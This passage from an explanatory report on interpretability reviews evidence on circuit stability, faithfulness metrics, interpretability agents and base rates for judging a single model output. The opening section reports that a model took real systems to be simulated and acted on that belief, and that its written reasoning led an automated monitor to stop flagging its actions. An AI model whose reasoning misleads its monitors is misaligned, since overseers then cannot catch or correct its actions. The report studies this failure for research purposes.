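The investigators therefore have fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 read the signs in a biased way and that its stated belief had little effect on its actions. They can only infer whether it knew the systems were real and where the bias came from. Anthropic searched its training records and found milder examples of the same kind of reasoning, but no single cause.

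The model's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, itself a language model. The monitor flagged about 50% of the Mythos 5 actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but about 1% when it could also read the reasoning. Like the model, it had apparently accepted the explanation that the systems were simulated.

Even so, Anthropic's investigators trust written reasoning and the models' answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust may become harder to justify. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted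 from trying to understand models completely to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring activations directly and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, investigators will have to rely more on the internal evidence that was weakest in the Mythos 5 case.

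## How often the verdict is right

Suppose an investigator has tested the Dallas prompt and concluded that the model reached "Austin" mostly through Texas. A repeat of the test might give a different result. The components the investigator found might matter for almost any prompt, with or without a state in it. A rival explanation might fit the same evidence equally well. Even if none of these problems arises, the conclusion could still be false. The best way to find out how often that happens is to try the method on cases whose answer is known. Researchers have studied all four problems, though mostly for whole tasks rather than single outputs.

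### Repeating the measurement

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 Small on two simple tasks. Repeating the calculation with the same prompt and contrasting prompt gives the same score, but scores varied between prompts from the same task, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. For example, if a connection's average score is 0.4, scores of 0.2 and 0.6 on individual prompts are ordinary. With attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

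The researchers then tested how stable the circuits are, using three tasks and three models (GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B). In one test, they drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

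| How the prompts changed | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random redraws from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New sets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Redrawing the same prompts did the most damage. A redraw leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it behaves like a smaller dataset.

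The search settings could matter even more. On the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and another gave a circuit of 10. Each circuit gave a different answer from the model on about a fifth of inputs, but the two shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086).

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 redraws. Their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing fringe would look less stable than it is.

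An investigator can't resample a single prompt but can vary almost everything else about the test. For the Dallas prompt, the investigator can replace Dallas with cities from ten different states instead of Oakland alone, reword the question, and rebuild the graph with a second transcoder. If patching the Texas activations has an effect when the contrast is Oakland but not when it is most of the other cities, the result depends on something particular to Oakland.

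### Whether the parts are specific to the task

A result can also repeat reliably because the method keeps finding the same general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani found this in circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, which is unlikely to have much to do with any particular task.

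Circuits made of neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by about 29 percentage points more than removing another task's, but few of those neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. When the researchers scored the same heads and MLPs on the same task with two different methods, the average overlap between the two circuits was 0.23. When they used one of those methods on two different tasks, it was 0.56. So if one person studies the Dallas prompt with one method and someone else studies the Oakland prompt with another, we can learn very little about the model from a difference between their circuits.

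Coarse circuits can be specific to a task. When the components found only in the addition circuit were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The investigator can run a similar check on the Dallas prompt by removing the proposed Texas route and then testing the model on "The capital of France is" and "36+59=". If the model fails on those too, the removal has damaged something more general than a route through Texas.

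### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR and, because it had only two hidden layers of three neurons, they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

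They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures that compute XOR:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, the first procedure computes two intermediate results, that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The second computes that $a$ is true without $b$. The researchers looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect that swapping a procedure's intermediate results should have. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure, so even a perfect match couldn't show which procedure the network used.

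As the network's hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, which might be a reason to expect less ambiguity in a language model that has learned a huge number of tasks. But the improvement levelled off after four gates. The last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits, and nobody can run the same count on a large language model.

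These numbers probably overstate the problem for the Dallas prompt. Both XOR procedures are general and always give the same answer, so confusing them wouldn't lead anyone to mistake a shortcut for a general route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for the explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. The evidence settles a question if every explanation in the class gives the same answer. If 50 circuits fit the results for the Dallas prompt and all of them go through Texas, the investigator doesn't need to know which one is right, but if one of them links Dallas straight to "Austin", the evidence doesn't yet support a verdict.

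### From an average effect to one prompt

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the Dallas prompt, they would be:

- **Association:** the model tends to answer correctly when Texas is readable in its activations.
- **Intervention:** replacing the state in the activations changes the answer on average, over a set of prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** on this prompt, the model would have answered differently if it had not represented Texas.

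A verdict about one output is a counterfactual claim, and an average effect across prompts can't establish it. Suppose removing a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the component matters on every prompt. An average effect of −1 could mean −1 on every prompt, or −2 on half of them and zero on the rest.

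This problem is very hard in medicine because nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient at the same time. Models are easier to study because the investigator can rerun the Dallas prompt with Texas replaced by California and see what that replacement does on that prompt.

Verdicts tend to go further than the experiments behind them. "Without Texas, the model would have failed" doesn't specify what replaces Texas or whether other heads may compensate for its loss, and different choices can give different answers. "The model would have been right even if it had never linked Dallas with Austin" goes further still, because nobody has made that change and making it might require retraining the model. To support such a claim, the investigator has to state explicitly how the two routes combine and what stays fixed, and test that account on changes that can be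 made. Joshi and colleagues say that guarantees for counterfactual claims are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

A pilot study labelled 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, partly because verbs such as "encodes" have no settled meaning in the field. Many of the judgements depend on how a reader interprets a single word.

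### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even for a fixed circuit and a fixed set of prompts, there is no single score for how well the circuit matches the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), by Joseph Miller and colleagues, lists six choices that an investigator has to make:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace whole components or single connections
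- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction of the swap
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the earlier studies that they reviewed had made the same six choices.

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated whole heads outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside it, which fits the way the circuit is defined, the figure rose to nearly 150%. Results for individual prompts varied enormously, and some were above 10,000%.

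The averaging method also matters, because a circuit can match the full model's average logit difference without matching the model on any single prompt. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit seems to recover 100%, but it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second.

The replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. If the investigator isolates a Texas route and sets everything else to zero, the route must also supply the information that the answer should be a capital. If the investigator instead sets everything else to its average value over questions about capitals, that information is already present. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their scores can't be compared.

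### Formal tests and known circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out three strict statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining parts should be unrelated to that of the full model.
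- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

Two of the circuits came from transformers that researchers built with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One transformer reversed a sequence, and the other calculated what share of its input was the letter x. Because the weights came from a known program, the researchers knew the true circuits.

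| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation, toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing names, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test, but both matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They were larger than they needed to be, since the researchers could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit without worsening the match.

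The damage from removing a circuit was a poor measure of the circuit's quality. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from other prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes if the data show no clear violation, so passing is easier with a small sample. The researchers didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

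Tracr models are useful because we know which mechanism produced each output, but they don't closely resemble large language models. Each one carries out a single short program and has learned nothing from text, so it has no memorised pairs like Dallas and Austin to compete with the program. A method that fails on a Tracr model is suspect, but success there doesn't show that the method would work on a model with two routes to the same answer.

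Even with a compiled model, the "true" circuit depends on the ablation method. An earlier test of three automated methods on Tracr models gave fairly weak results. Miller and colleagues noticed that the test defined the true circuit by setting other connections to zero, but the methods searched by swapping in activations from other inputs. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, even though the circuits were made of connections. When Miller and colleagues made the search match the definition, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

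Models with a planted behaviour, such as answering differently for Alice and Bob, are more realistic, but researchers know only which behaviour they trained, not which internal steps produce it. The nearest thing to an error rate for single outputs is probably the 72–78% accuracy of Saynova and colleagues' classifier, though its labels came from filters for surface cues and may sometimes be wrong.

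### When AI agents do the interpreting

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to run these experiments, which adds new sources of error. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as patching, and described the component's function. GPT-5 then judged how well these descriptions matched the published ones.

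The agent did fairly well by this measure, but the researchers found several reasons not to trust the scores. When they asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without any data, it listed the heads and their functions from memory, though during the analysis it hadn't mentioned recognising the task. For another circuit, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. A correct explanation might therefore come from the experiments, from recall or from an informed guess, and the investigator has the same uncertainty about "Austin".

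The researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones to separate these possibilities. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent did use the evidence. Its accuracy may have held steady before that because it was relying on memory, or because it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

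The published answers weren't always reliable either. One paper described a head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent's results also varied considerably from run to run. Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't consistently work better than showing a model a fixed set of results once.

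*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that current tools for looking inside models, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), have not clearly helped interpretability agents in practice. Agents that only observe a model's behaviour can also give useful explanations, as long as those explanations predict what the model does in new cases.

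The Dallas prompt is a particularly bad test for an agent because the published account of it is well known, so an agent may be biased toward finding Texas. An unpublished two-step question would be a better test. The investigator could also give the agent results from a different prompt and check whether its conclusion changes.

### Base rates

How far to trust a flagged answer depends on how common shortcuts are. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of a model's right answers come from a shallow route. A test flags 90% of the shallow answers (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the general ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 right answers, the results would be:

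| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| General | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged answer is really shallow is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{45}{140} \approx 32\%$$

So about two-thirds of the flagged answers would be false alarms. If 40% of right answers were shallow, the same test would flag 360 shallow answers and 60 general ones, and 86% of the flags would be correct. A base rate that high is plausible for famous facts, given what Saynova and colleagues found when they rechecked the recall prompts. The investigator should therefore estimate the base rate from questions like the Dallas one, not from all the questions the model answers.

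A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the investigator applies another test with the same 90% rates to the 140 flagged answers. If its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about 40 shallow answers and 10 general ones, so about 81% of the remaining flags will be correct. If it errs on exactly the same answers, the figure will stay at 32%. Methods that read the same activations in similar ways are likely to be closer to the second case.

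The test's accuracy is usually also uncertain. If the investigator has tried it on only 20 answers known to come from a general route and it cleared 18 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so with a base rate of 5%, the share of correct flags could be from 14% to 61%.

### Reporting a verdict

A reader can judge a verdict only if the report includes the rival routes, the contrast, how far different methods agreed, and the error rate on known cases. The table fills in such a report for the Dallas prompt, using Lindsey and colleagues' results from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

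| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rivals | State first; direct association between city and capital |
| Contrast | Oakland and California in place of Dallas and Texas |
| Main result | Activating California in place of Texas gave "Sacramento" |
| Evidence for the rival | The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to "Austin" |
| Agreement between methods | The graph and the swaps agreed, but both used the same transcoder |
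| Repeats | Swaps to other places also worked, some only at greater strength |
| Error rate on known cases | Unknown; graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Verdict | Two-step route, with an unknown amount of support from a shortcut |

An entry of "unknown" keeps the reader from treating a convincing graph as a measured probability. To replace it with a number, the investigator could fine-tune copies of the model on invented cities, some with only a memorised capital and others with a state and a capital to combine, and count how often the method gives the right verdict. The investigator should also count how often the method gives no verdict. If a method answers only a quarter of the time and 95% of its answers are right, it gives the right verdict in about 24% of cases, so reporting only the 95% would greatly overstate its usefulness.

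### How far researchers can hope to read a model

Researchers disagree about whether detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms are worth pursuing. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick measurable tasks that would bring them closer to a larger goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. By this standard, a method for studying the Dallas prompt might be worth using if it predicts which other cities the model will get wrong, even if its graph doesn't match the model's steps.

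Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which have failed when the inputs changed. In the Dallas case, a method might predict errors well just by detecting how famous each city is. Such a method would not help determine how the model answered a question about a famous city. This is a good reason to choose tasks carefully and test methods on unfamiliar inputs, and a pragmatist could accept it too.

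*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, is much more hopeful about reading mechanisms directly. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model that had supplied much of the evidence for superposition. He attributes these neurons to flaws in the model's design, which he says weak interpretability tools made look worse. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with later design improvements and the same size and training data.

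Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls his essay on this a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports some responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata accepts that the work isn't a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on language models.

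Hilton's figure and Cammarata's hope are easier to reconcile for a single output than for a whole model, because explaining one answer may require very little of the model. If the model's neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata thinks, an investigator could look directly for neurons that represent Texas and avoid the errors that a transcoder introduces. But few neurons recur across examples of a task, so the investigator might have to rebuild the explanation for each prompt. They would also still have to intervene on any Texas neuron to check that it affected the answer.
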